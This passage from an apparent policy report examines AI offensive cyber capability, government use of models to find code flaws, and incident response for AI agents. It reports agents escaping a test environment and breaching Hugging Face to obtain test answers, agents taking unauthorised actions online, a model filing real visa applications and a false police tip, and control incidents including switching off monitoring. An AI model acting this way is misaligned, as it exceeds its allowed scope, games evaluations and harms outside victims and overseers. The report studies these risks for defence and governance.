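| Critical systems become more vulnerable to advanced attackers if defences lag | Realistic possibility | Hard to check without a measure of vulnerability |
| Fully automated, advanced attacks from start to finish | Unlikely | Two models came close on Zero Energy, but the attacks in the November report were not advanced |

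The NCSC was most accurate about how the tools would spread. In 2025 it expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on available models, adapt commercial AI security-testing tools, and sell the results as a service. The misuse of red-teaming frameworks and the illegal reselling seen in the autumn closely resemble what it expected.

The NCSC's judgement on full automation has held up less well. It wrote that skilled people would need to stay involved in advanced attacks, but GPT-6.2 Astra got through a carefully secured network without human help. However, the judgement was about real attacks, whereas AISI's models started with a connection to the network and faced no defenders. It is also unclear whether "to 2027" means the start or the end of that year, so the judgement may apply for another twelve months.

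The NCSC's newer outlook is more specific than its 2025 description of a general growth in the threat to infrastructure. In the annual review, the agency judged that criminals were highly likely to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. It also expected China and Russia to use AI routinely in their cyber operations by then. Outsiders will be able to check the ransomware forecast if investigators can tell whether AI powered the malware.

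NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review, still considers AI unlikely to change what hostile groups want and highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. The review also predicted that the "structural advantage" would stay with defenders, who control their own systems and can decide what counts as normal behaviour on them. Chismon's view that AI favours attackers is compatible with this prediction if it applies only to the next few years, until defenders learn to automate safely.

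### The December 1 post

On December 1, the day AISI released its Zero Energy results, the NCSC published a blog post by Peter Haigh. Its title, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, is stronger than anything in the spring advice. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes the post in detail.

Haigh's main evidence was Zero Energy, where the best models had found and carried out a complex attack. He also used AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by four to six months, and concluded that open models would likely reach comparable hacking ability during 2027. Four to six months from November would be spring, so his forecast leaves a sensible margin. The NCSC says any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is now likely to be out of date.

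The post asks technical teams to start with everything connected to the internet. They should remove access wherever a system doesn't need it, and move many of the rest behind a login service or a virtual private network that only approved users can enter. They should fix vulnerabilities in what is still exposed "within hours (rather than days)" and watch continuously for signs of intrusion. If they cannot scan, patch or monitor an old system, they should plan to replace or remove it, and assume until then that an attacker may already be inside.

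The last priority is the rest of the network. The NCSC recommends passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device, and a second login step where passkeys aren't possible. It also wants organisations to keep tested backups, practise responding to incidents and remove unsupported software.

The NCSC acknowledged that none of this was new, but the demand for fixes within hours gives organisations a much more specific target than the April letter did. Many will find it hard to meet. A hospital with a small IT team may have nobody at work when a fix appears on a Saturday night, and installing it untested risks the kind of outage Chismon described in September. This is a good reason to put exposure first. A team might be able to test and install a fix in an evening if it has five systems on the internet, but not if it has two hundred.

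Little testing supports the NCSC's warning about British company networks. The NCSC wrote that it was "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise a proportion of these networks, especially those that fall short of Cyber Essentials or the Cyber Assessment Framework, its more demanding scheme for essential services. "Possible" is not a term on the yardstick, "perhaps likely" is vaguer than "likely", and "a proportion" could mean 5% or 60%. AISI had tested the models on one fictional company's network. If AISI also tested them on a network that only just met Cyber Essentials and one that met the stricter framework, the NCSC could tell organisations how much protection each scheme provides.

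### What happened to AISI's caveats

AISI attached many caveats to the Zero Energy results. It had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router gave the models more access than AISI had intended. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) mentions the safeguards in its introduction, where a hurried reader has a fair chance of seeing the caveat.

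The NCSC's post kept the most important qualification, warning that the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It also said that attacks by the latest models would likely be detectable. AISI's test provides no evidence for this, because it did not examine whether the models could avoid detection. The NCSC may have been relying on the noisy attacks it saw in the autumn, but those mostly involved cheaper models and ready-made frameworks, and attacks by stronger models might be harder to detect.

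Press coverage varied more between headlines and articles than between publications. Zorz listed nearly every caveat from AISI's technical report, including that a network with no cloud services is unusual today. Constantin explained the disabled safeguards and the misconfiguration under a separate heading, but the article's headline featured the fastest run instead of a typical one.

Shorter items left out more detail. The headline and summary of Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP story, are accurate but don't mention the safeguards. The same is true of Kovacs's *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026). The Polish headline of Benchmark.pl's *ChatGPT złamał brytyjskie zabezpieczenia w 5 godzin. Eksperci budowali je miesiącami* (2026) translates in part as "ChatGPT broke British security in 5 hours." A reader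 could easily conclude that a chatbot anyone can use had broken into real British systems, although the summary explains that this was a test environment.

Officials, like journalists, left out qualifications. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, posted on X that the models "blew through" the tests and that AISI had expected the range to last much longer. His post has no caveats, and his phrase became Constantin's headline. In November, the NCSC's press release *Cyber chief* included its finding that an AI-powered ransomware attack on infrastructure was "highly likely" by 2028, but the headline states that the country is "facing AI-powered attacks" within two years. The headline omits the probability, although the NCSC uses a formal scale so that readers will know how sure it is.

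### Early warning or false alarm

The main reason to warn early is that replacing an old system can take longer than open models need to catch up. If the NCSC waited until criminals were using a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, many organisations would start preparing only after the first attacks. The June statement was useful in this respect because it came about three months before AI-assisted attacks began to rise.

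A false alarm would also do relatively little harm, because the recommended steps protect against current threats. A hospital that removes its old booking server from the internet is safer from the frameworks criminals used in the autumn, even if no one attacks it with anything as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra.

Sceptics can point out that Zero Energy had no one who might notice the attack, which is often how real attacks are stopped. Other tests also suggest that models still fail against difficult real targets. When Irregular tested models on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on hard challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". GPT-6 Astra was also one of the two models that solved Zero Energy, so success on that range does not mean a model can defeat every well-protected product.

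Overstating the danger also carries risks. Between April and December, British organisations received at least six official warnings with much the same advice, and managers who see no attack after several warnings may stop reading them. Boards that see headlines about a model defeating expert defences in five hours for $50 could also wrongly conclude that spending on security is pointless.

The attacks the NCSC reported in November are reason enough for an organisation with unmaintained systems on the internet to act, whether or not Zero Energy exaggerates the threat. The disagreement matters more to a bank or power company that already maintains its systems well and has staff watching them. AISI's results give such a company good reason to check how quickly its staff would notice an intruder and cut off the affected machines, but they are weak evidence that its defences would fail.

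## Using advanced AI to find flaws in government systems

An organisation can follow the NCSC's advice to fix weaknesses quickly only if it knows where they are. In 2026, the British government ran a month-long pilot in which teams from nine government organisations used frontier models to search official source code for weaknesses, with help from AISI and NCSC specialists. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a paper from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre (GC3), a joint unit of the NCSC and DSIT, describes the pilot.

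### A month of searching public code

The teams met in person every week. GC3 gave them access to models, let them build their own tools, and noted what worked so that others could build on it the following week.

They searched only code that departments had already published. The British government publishes new source code by default, with exceptions for specific reasons, and checks it before publication, so GC3 could send the code to AI companies with little further review. Attackers can read the same code, so departments had a good reason to search it first.

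The teams reported 407 findings. The most serious flaws would have let an outsider get past a login, read private data or run commands on a government computer. Departments already knew about some of the flaws and had other protections in place, but they had not known about the rest. The departments fixed all the critical flaws and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

One critical flaw involved GitHub, a website where developers store and discuss code. A department had set up GitHub to run automatic steps whenever someone posted a comment in a certain format on a proposed code change. GitHub normally restricts automatic steps on changes that strangers propose, but this restriction does not cover steps started by a comment. One of the steps ran text from the comment as a command. A stranger could have used this to steal the access keys on the machine running the steps,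 and then perhaps to approve malicious changes to the code behind an important government service.

### What a finding costs

GC3 spent £13,000 on tokens, or about £32 per finding and £1,400 per organisation. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, told a conference that models were helping the government discover vulnerabilities that would previously have taken "weeks or months" to find, according to *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”* (Witts, 2026).

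The £32 per finding leaves out most of the cost, above all staff time. GC3 did not publish how many people took part, but if each organisation sent three people for one day a week over four weeks, they would have worked 108 days in total. At £400 a day, staff would have cost about £43,000, or £106 per finding, more than three times as much as the models. This estimate excludes the AISI and NCSC specialists and the cost of repairs.

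Dividing by 407 also counts every finding as equally useful, although some of the weaknesses already had protections. If only one finding in ten had led to a repair, the tokens would have cost about £320 per repair. That would still be a low price for discovering a flaw like the GitHub one.

### How the teams filtered their findings

One team passed each repository (a project's store of code) through six stages, which it called triage, validator, auditor, tracer, judge and summary. At each stage, an AI agent read and challenged the previous stage's work. The names suggest each agent's role. For example, if the triage agent flagged a web form that seemed to accept any file, the validator would check whether the code really does this, the auditor would examine the surrounding code, and the tracer would follow an uploaded file to see where it ends up. The judge would then decide how serious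 the flaw is, and the summary agent would write it up.

In one real case, the pipeline lowered a finding's rating after finding a backup mechanism in place. People decided what to escalate. A team member checked every line, confirmed that the weakness was exposed and dealt with false alarms.

Another team started with ordinary scanning programs, which apply fixed rules and give the same answer every time. Gitleaks, for example, looks for passwords and keys that developers have left in code by mistake, and Trivy looks for components with known vulnerabilities. The team ranked the results in a document and gave it to a model. The model used the results as leads and read the code itself, using standard catalogues of software weaknesses. Separate agents then tried to combine findings into attack routes. For instance, a leaked password may be harmless on its own but serious if another flaw exposes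 the login page that accepts it. Finally, a model checked whether the findings were valid.

A third department wrote five reusable sets of instructions for auditing hundreds of services, so that different staff would check every repository the same way.

All three methods narrowed the model's task. A model asked to find every flaw in a large project can produce plausible reports much faster than people can check them. GC3 concluded that pipeline design mattered more than the choice of model, and that many models at or near the frontier were about equally good at scanning code. The best findings still depended on people who could break the problem down and knew the wider context. For example, the people who work on a service may be the only ones who know that its "test" server holds real patient records.

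The pilot was not a controlled comparison, since the teams used different methods on different code. GC3's conclusion about models applies only to scanning code. When AISI attacked one of its own systems, every model found something worth fixing, but only the most capable ones linked several flaws into a working attack. On Zero Energy, whether the attack succeeded depended on the model. A department with little money could reasonably use a cheaper model for routine code checks and save the strongest one for testing a whole system.

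### What AISI learned from a real system

GC3 did not list who contributed what to the pilot. AISI had already measured what the models could do and researched how task design affects their results. The NCSC had published ten questions for organisations that want to use AI to search for flaws. In that guidance, Ruth C, head of its vulnerability management group, warned organisations not to rush and advised them to ask first what they wanted to achieve and whether AI was the best way to do it, according to Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

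AISI also ran a two-week exercise on its own cloud research platform, which it describes in *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*. AISI used a staging version of the platform, a separate copy with the same defences but no real data or users. The imagined attacker had an ordinary researcher's access and wanted to reach other people's data or steal passwords and keys.

AISI tried three methods. In the simplest, a coding agent read the platform's source code and reported problems. In another, an autonomous agent probed the running system. In the third, a security researcher directed a model and approved each action before it ran.

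Having the model read the source code produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" flaws, but many of these flaws were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate compromises by AISI's engineers, and others were harmless because of protections elsewhere in the code. Only the most experienced engineers could tell these from serious flaws, so this method took the most staff time, although it was the easiest to start.

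The other two methods both found a five-step attack that let an ordinary user access colleagues' work and data. One model found it for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed this attack.

On a real system, somebody has to investigate each false alarm, and that person is often the one best able to fix the genuine flaws. Tests on a cyber range could not have revealed this burden, because a model that follows a wrong lead there wastes tokens, and testers care mainly about whether it reaches the goal.

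The exercise also tested real monitoring, which Zero Energy did not. A basic commercial alerting system missed everything the autonomous agent did. A more advanced one detected repeated attempts to take on other accounts' permissions and unexpected network traffic. The NCSC later said attacks by the latest models would likely be detectable. AISI's result suggests this depends heavily on the organisation's monitoring system.

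### The second pilot and the October extension

GC3 planned a second phase with more departments, more models and unpublished government code. Such code is harder to work with because a department has to decide whether it can safely send it to an AI company. But it may also contain flaws that outsiders have had no chance to report.

On October 12, 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that two pilots had identified and addressed more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, and that the government would extend the programme. If the total includes the first pilot's 407 findings, the second contributed at least about 600. The second pilot may have done more than search code, since the Cabinet Office said the pilots had also helped detect potential threats.

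The total of 1,000 probably overstates how many dangerous vulnerabilities departments fixed. The same announcement also calls them "potential" vulnerabilities, and a department could "address" one by deciding that an existing protection is good enough. A breakdown by severity and the number that needed a repair would be more informative.

### Cyber Shield

The NCSC has a more ambitious plan, a national system called Cyber Shield in which AI agents would find weaknesses and eventually fix them. Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure* traces the idea to the security minister, Dan Jarvis, who outlined it in April 2026. GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, said in May that the agency had a blueprint, and the NCSC published details on July 7.

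Pairs of AI agents would work inside critical infrastructure, under the control of the organisations that own it. A "red" agent would probe a system for weaknesses while a "blue" agent defended it. At a water company, for instance, the red agent might discover that anyone on the internet can open the login page for a set of pumps, and the blue agent could then block outside access.

Cyber Shield needs six main functions, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. Automated scanning of British networks already exists in some form, but fully autonomous repair does not. The NCSC acknowledged that some functions need significant research. Testing would begin with government and critical sectors. The NCSC gave no timeline and invited AI developers, universities and infrastructure operators to help. The Stack's *The UK wants AI agents running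 national level cyber ops* mentions plans to combine scanning data into a picture of the whole country's exposure, which no single company could produce.

Autonomous repair will be the hardest part, for the reasons the NCSC's Dave Chismon gave two months after the July post. If the water company's engineers use that login page to control the pumps at night, blocking it would lock them out. In GC3's pilot, people decided what to escalate, and AISI found that models often overrated the flaws they reported. An agent that acted on every such report would make many unnecessary changes to working systems. National scanning is much safer to start with, because a false alarm wastes time but does not shut anything down.

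### The American clearinghouse

The US executive order of June 2026 called for a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and help distribute fixes. The administration launched it on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the order's deadline.

Gold Eagle is meant to reduce duplicated work. If ten banks use AI to scan the same free software library, they may all find the same flaw and send ten reports to the volunteer who maintains it. Gold Eagle would check the reports and merge them into one. Reports that meet its criteria open a case in VINCE, an existing platform for coordinating disclosure with software makers (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built VINCE, and its CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) handles many of the cases.

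The Treasury leads Gold Eagle, with support from CISA and the Department of War. The White House order required the Treasury to consult the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, but gave NIST no role in the clearinghouse. The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan had proposed an information-sharing centre that the Department of Homeland Security would lead with the National Cyber Director's office and CAISI, NIST's AI institute. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy compares Gold Eagle to that centre. NIST maintains the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalogue of known flaws, but most flaws appear there only after someone has disclosed them.

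| | GC3's pilot | Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Joint unit of the NCSC and DSIT | Treasury, with CISA and the Department of War |
| Role of the AI institute | AISI specialists worked with the teams | None in the order |
| Where it looks for flaws | Government code | Software that companies, infrastructure and government use |
| Who makes the repairs | Departments that own the code | Mostly software makers and volunteers |

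Gold Eagle is operating, at least in part. The White House (2026) said at the launch that the clearinghouse had begun to take in and prioritise vulnerabilities, but gave no figures. The Record reported in *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* that officials were still building a way to pass them on without leaks. CERT/CC announced in *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* that CISA planned to open a new version of the platform, VINCE-NT, on September 17 and to require it for all reports to the agency after November 17. Water companies are linked to the clearinghouse through their information-sharing body, WaterISAC, which takes part.

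Gold Eagle's funding and legal basis are less secure. The Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse in fiscal year 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gold Eagle also relies on the 2015 information-sharing law, whose protections were due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A senior White House official told reporters in July that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. Congress has since renewed it, but only until December, Constantin reported. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said companies also needed clearer legal protection before reporting flaws that have no fix yet, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*.

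Security specialists disagreed about whether the government should run such a service. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Alex Stamos of the security firm Corridor said that the private sector was already doing the job well. He also objected to the Treasury's role because Congress had assigned CISA to raise awareness of vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it spared software makers false and duplicate reports. But she warned that a central store of unfixed flaws would let a successful intruder "hit the bug jackpot all in one place".

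GC3's pilot raises the same concern on a smaller scale, because a list of 407 weaknesses in government code would also interest a spy. A department can reduce the danger by fixing the worst flaws quickly and limiting who can see the list. Gold Eagle has to tell outsiders about a flaw to get it fixed, and may then have to protect the information until the software maker finishes the fix.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

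*White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that analysts were already asking whether Gold Eagle could get flaws fixed, not whether it could find more. GC3 raised the same problem after its pilot, writing that "finding isn't the same as fixing". Its teams still had to send each confirmed flaw through the departments' normal process for testing and installing fixes.

Suppose a department receives 50 flaw reports a week from its AI models but can check and repair only 10. The backlog would grow by 40 a week and pass 2,000 within a year. Buying more tokens would only lengthen the list. Better filtering would help more, because the department could direct its 10 weekly repairs to the flaws an attacker is most likely to use.

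Attackers have also become faster. In March 2026, the security company Mandiant said that attackers exploited flaws an average of seven days before fixes were available, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The NCSC advises installing fixes within hours, but until a fix exists, an organisation can only take the system offline, restrict access to it or watch it closely. The average presumably covers only flaws that attackers used, so it should not be applied to every weakness a model reports.

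Saini's *Security and Vendor response* describes security companies that give fixes to paying subscribers or selected partners before telling the public, because they say attackers can turn a published fix into a working exploit within hours. Saini objects that the security of free software would then depend on subscriptions and membership schemes. A local council that cannot pay could remain exposed for longer than a large bank that uses the same software.

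Gold Eagle could help by distributing fixes and telling infrastructure operators which to install first. The government knows more than most companies about which flaws hostile states are using. But Moussouris said that CERT/CC did not have enough analysts for a programme of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that without more funding, submissions could wait weeks or months for review. A report delayed by a month would often arrive too late, even if AI had found the flaw quickly.

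The shortage of repair staff is a better reason to control the order and pace of the search than to search less, because attackers can scan public code with similar models. AISI's five-step attack cost less than £150 to find. A department could start with systems on the internet, have its experts confirm the serious findings, and scan the next batch of code only after dealing with them. British departments can do this because they own the code they search. Gold Eagle cannot control how quickly outside researchers send it reports, so it needs enough analysts to keep up.

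## Preparing for incidents caused by AI agents

An AI agent can break into a computer system without anyone telling it to. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous agent had breached its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that agents built on two OpenAI models had left an isolated test environment during an evaluation of their hacking ability. They then broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

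Like any victim of a break-in, Hugging Face had to find out what the intruder had accessed and block its way in, and a cyber security agency can help with that. But there was no criminal to identify, and repairs at Hugging Face could not stop the agents from breaking in somewhere else. The cause was in OpenAI's models, its instructions to them and its test environment. An AI institute has staff who can study those things, but it does not normally respond to break-ins, and a victim would have little reason to call it.

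An institute can also cause an incident itself. In July, AISI's agents took unauthorised action on the internet during its own tests. When this happens, someone outside the institute has to be able to investigate.

Some agent incidents don't look like break-ins, so a cyber security agency looking for intruders would miss them. In May and August, an Anthropic model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the real State Department website when it was supposed to fill in a practice version of a government form. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the department processed none of the applications and said its systems were never compromised.

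Criminals also use agents, which makes the cause of an incident harder to establish. On November 30, CISA issued an alert about Artex and similar attack frameworks, and a day later the FBI issued Countershift, a six-step programme of defences (Zurier, 2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*). In those attacks, a person deliberately uses the agent against a victim. The victim's records may look much the same when an agent causes harm without being directed to, because they show what the agent did but not who, if anyone, sent it.

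### What counts as a control incident

On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten key practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of agents. The practices are voluntary. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but may also apply to those that deploy such agents.

Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), published in CyberScoop the same day, covers the same document, which gives federal guidance on sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test agents. The article's link leads to an unrelated CISA file on election mail, but its quotations match the key practices word for word and it names the same three authors.

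In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that it was not instructed to take, and these actions compromise policies, controls or security measures that its operator imposed to limit the task or ensure human oversight. These restrictions can be implicit, so the operator doesn't need to have forbidden the exact action in writing. An incident counts even if it harms nobody outside the company.

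An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent follows a hidden instruction in an email, the agencies treat its action as instructed and the case as primarily an attack. Staff may need days to work out which kind of case they have. Suppose a company's purchasing agent pays the wrong supplier. The agent may have exceeded its task, or a fraudster may have planted an instruction in an invoice. The company has to stop the payments and save the records before it knows which happened.

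American law already defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that endangers information or a computer system, or violates the law or security policies. The agencies explain that a cybersecurity incident targets a system or information, whereas a control incident originates with the AI. The Hugging Face breach appears to have been both. A control incident can also happen without hacking, for instance if an agent makes an unauthorised payment, contacts outsiders or moves machinery.

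The agencies also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, staff might discover after a test that a wrong setting would have let the agent reach the internet, although it never tried.

When the NSA announced the guidance on October 20, it described control incidents more loosely, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that switched off its monitoring inside a sealed test might not fit that description, but it would meet the guidance's definition. The guidance's broader definition is more useful because companies can learn from such incidents before anyone outside gets hurt.

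### Five stages and ten practices

| Stage | Key practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls. 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond. |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Check and secure the monitoring itself. |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity. |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes. |
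| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. |

The agencies built the key practices on two NIST documents, the Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and the incident response guide SP 800-61r3. Many recommendations include a code from the framework. For instance, the advice to give an agent only the access its task requires refers to the framework's rule on access permissions for people and devices. A security team that already uses the framework can therefore find its existing controls and see which ones need to change for agents. NIST's framework treats reporting as part of the response, while the key practices make it a separate stage.

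Other advice is specific to agents. Developers should tell an agent clearly where its task ends, and should expect agents to often find and exploit weaknesses in a test environment. Developers should also decide in advance how to respond to particular events and be able to stop an agent quickly.

Preparation also includes drills, a way for outsiders to report incidents, and partnerships with independent auditors. Johnson notes that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, including METR. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Checking these monitoring systems is one of the more important practices, because a company whose monitoring AI misses an incident may have no other way to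 notice it.

Hoefer says that after an incident, the developer should reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and write a report on the lessons. The logs should be hard to tamper with. According to Johnson, the agencies want executives to hear about the risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart a project. A research team that has lost a week to an incident has an interest in restarting early, so it makes sense to involve someone more senior.

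The agencies ask each company to set its own severity scores, and they list such scores among the areas for future work. Some of the practices may apply only to more severe incidents. Until there is a common scale, one company could report an event that another treats as routine.

### Whom to tell, and when

The reporting practices cover reports to affected parties, the government and the public. Telling the affected party quickly matters most at first, because only the owner of a system can lock accounts or restore deleted files. Hoefer reports that developers can share information about incidents and near misses with NIST, the NSA and CISA. CISA could then warn other organisations, the NSA could check for signs of a foreign attacker, and NIST's CAISI could look for the same behaviour in other models.

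Neither Johnson nor Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, mentions a deadline for any of these reports. A week earlier, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force had said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. This was the task force's first "action", according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. On October 15, the day before the key practices came out, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, to design a process for reporting incidents to federal officials. Developers therefore had guidance from three agencies and a separate demand from the White House, which had no reporting process yet.

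A requirement to report incidents "immediately" also needs a starting point. In July, another Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, days after detection but more than two months after the event. A deadline that starts at detection would have changed little in this case, while better monitoring would have saved much more time.

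According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration's unpublished framework for frontier models has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that models cause before release. The tenth practice covers such incidents but is voluntary.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that NIST's guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly fair, because the guidance is written for developers. Developers should warn victims and accept reports from them, but a victim can use a developer's reporting channel only if it knows which developer to contact. When Hugging Face publicly disclosed the incident, OpenAI had not yet identified itself as the developer.

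### British plans and the cyber bill

Britain is at an earlier stage, and the NCSC and AISI are still working out how to respond to agent incidents. When the Cabinet Office announced this work on October 12, it warned that a major incident could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. A crisis committee that meets the next morning can be quick enough for a flood, but an agent could contact thousands of organisations overnight. The announcement did not put either body in charge of the response.

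The plans for near-miss reporting and for changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill are also unfinished. The changes may cover loss of control, in which an autonomous system evades human oversight. As of October 12, the bill was not yet law, and the government still had to work out the details of any changes with members of Parliament, technical experts and the operators who would carry them out.

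The bill's original version, which the government introduced in November 2025, would already speed up reporting. Operators of essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, would have to notify their regulator and the NCSC of a significant incident within 24 hours and send them a full report within 72. The existing rules, from 2018, require a report to the regulator within 72 hours. Under both sets of rules, a hospital would have to report a significant incident in which an agent disrupted its systems, but the developer testing the agent would not. The government would need reports from developers as well to learn about near misses, in which no operator's services are disrupted.

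### Japan's incident response system

J-AISI's approach is mainly for organisations that use AI. Its AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS) is a conceptual framework, not software. Nimura presented it in May 2026 at NIST's workshop on AI incidents.

Tests before deployment can't fully predict an AI system's behaviour, so Nimura argued that organisations should also test how well they can respond to incidents, including by recreating past ones. AI-IRS builds on NIST's SP 800-61r3 and adds two measures for AI.

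Observability is how quickly staff can tell that an incident is happening and which part of the system is causing it. Controllability is how well they can stop that part alone and have people take over its work. Suppose a hospital uses one agent to manage appointments and another to send reminders, and some reminders go to the wrong patients. Good observability lets staff trace the error to the reminder agent. If they also have good controllability, they can switch that agent off and have receptionists call patients while the appointment system keeps running. Otherwise, they would have to shut down everything to stop the errors.

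An incident may also begin in a supplier's model or service. Nimura proposed a common format for listing the components of an AI system, shared procedures for containing incidents, and an early warning network. If one hospital found a fault in a widely used model, others could then check whether they had it too. The network was still a proposal in May, and the framework has little guidance on how to prepare staff and managers.

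AI-IRS and the American key practices fit together fairly well because both build on NIST's SP 800-61 and they cover different stages of a model's life. In November, NIST listed updating SP 800-61 among its future work, along with clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

### CISA's 2025 playbook

CISA published an earlier guide, the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, in January 2025. It explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities with CISA and its partners, and how CISA may use that information. For example, a company that discovers an attack on its chatbot could send CISA the technical details so CISA can warn others with similar products.

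CISA developed the playbook through two exercises with industry. In the second, it tested a draft with AI companies and infrastructure operators that were adopting AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. This let the agency check, before a real incident, whether both groups could use the same procedure.

The exercises took place before agents had caused incidents like the one at Hugging Face. According to SecurityWeek, the first was about threats to AI systems and anything connected to them. That description fits a poisoned chatbot well but hardly fits the visa applications, because the model worked and the government's systems were intact. The playbook is still useful for passing technical details to CISA, but the October practices are a better guide for a developer whose agent has exceeded its instructions.

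### One incident in two countries

Suppose an American developer leaves an unreleased agent working on a software task over a weekend. Without being told to, the agent enters the network of a company that runs appointment systems for hospitals in both countries and deletes records. On Saturday morning, receptionists find some appointments missing.

| Step | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
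| Notice the agent's actions | The developer | The same developer, since no British body monitors its tests |
| Help the victims | CISA and the FBI | The NCSC |
| Report the disruption | Mostly voluntary at federal level | Compulsory for essential services if the disruption is serious enough |
| Connect the disruption to a model | No one assigned | No one assigned |
| Report the agent's role | The developer, voluntarily under the key practices | The developer, if it chooses to |
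| Examine the model | CAISSI, if the developer agrees | AISI, if the developer agrees |
| Warn other organisations | CISA | The NCSC |
| Decide when to restart the agent | The developer's executives | The same executives |

In the United States, CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require civilian federal agencies to report incidents, but reporting is voluntary for everyone else. A 2022 law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), will require many infrastructure operators to report too once CISA's final rule takes effect. The proposed rule would give them 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*. In September 2026, important details of the rule were still uncertain (Poireault, 2026, *US*). Like the British bill, CIRCIA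 is meant to collect reports from victims.

The biggest gap is in connecting the victim's report with the developer's. If an AI agent attacks hospitals in both countries on a Saturday, CISA and the NCSC may each be helping them look for a criminal while the developer's staff are off work. If the developer notices on Monday and tells CAISI, someone at CAISI has to realise that the developer's report and CISA's describe the same event. In Britain, the NCSC would have the hospitals' account, and AISI might hear the developer's if it has a good relationship with the company. Neither government has publicly assigned anyone to match the two accounts.

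Connecting the incident at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents seems to have depended on Hugging Face going public. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), the available evidence suggests that OpenAI learned of its agents' escape only about a week later, from Hugging Face's announcement. A smaller company might have repaired its systems without announcing it, and OpenAI might have found out much later.

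Who would coordinate the agencies is also unsettled. The White House's National Security Council has often handled work that crosses departments, but Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* points out that the June 2026 executive order on frontier AI gives it no role. The Super Intelligence Force could coordinate the agencies, although CISA, which would be helping the hospitals, was not named as a member.

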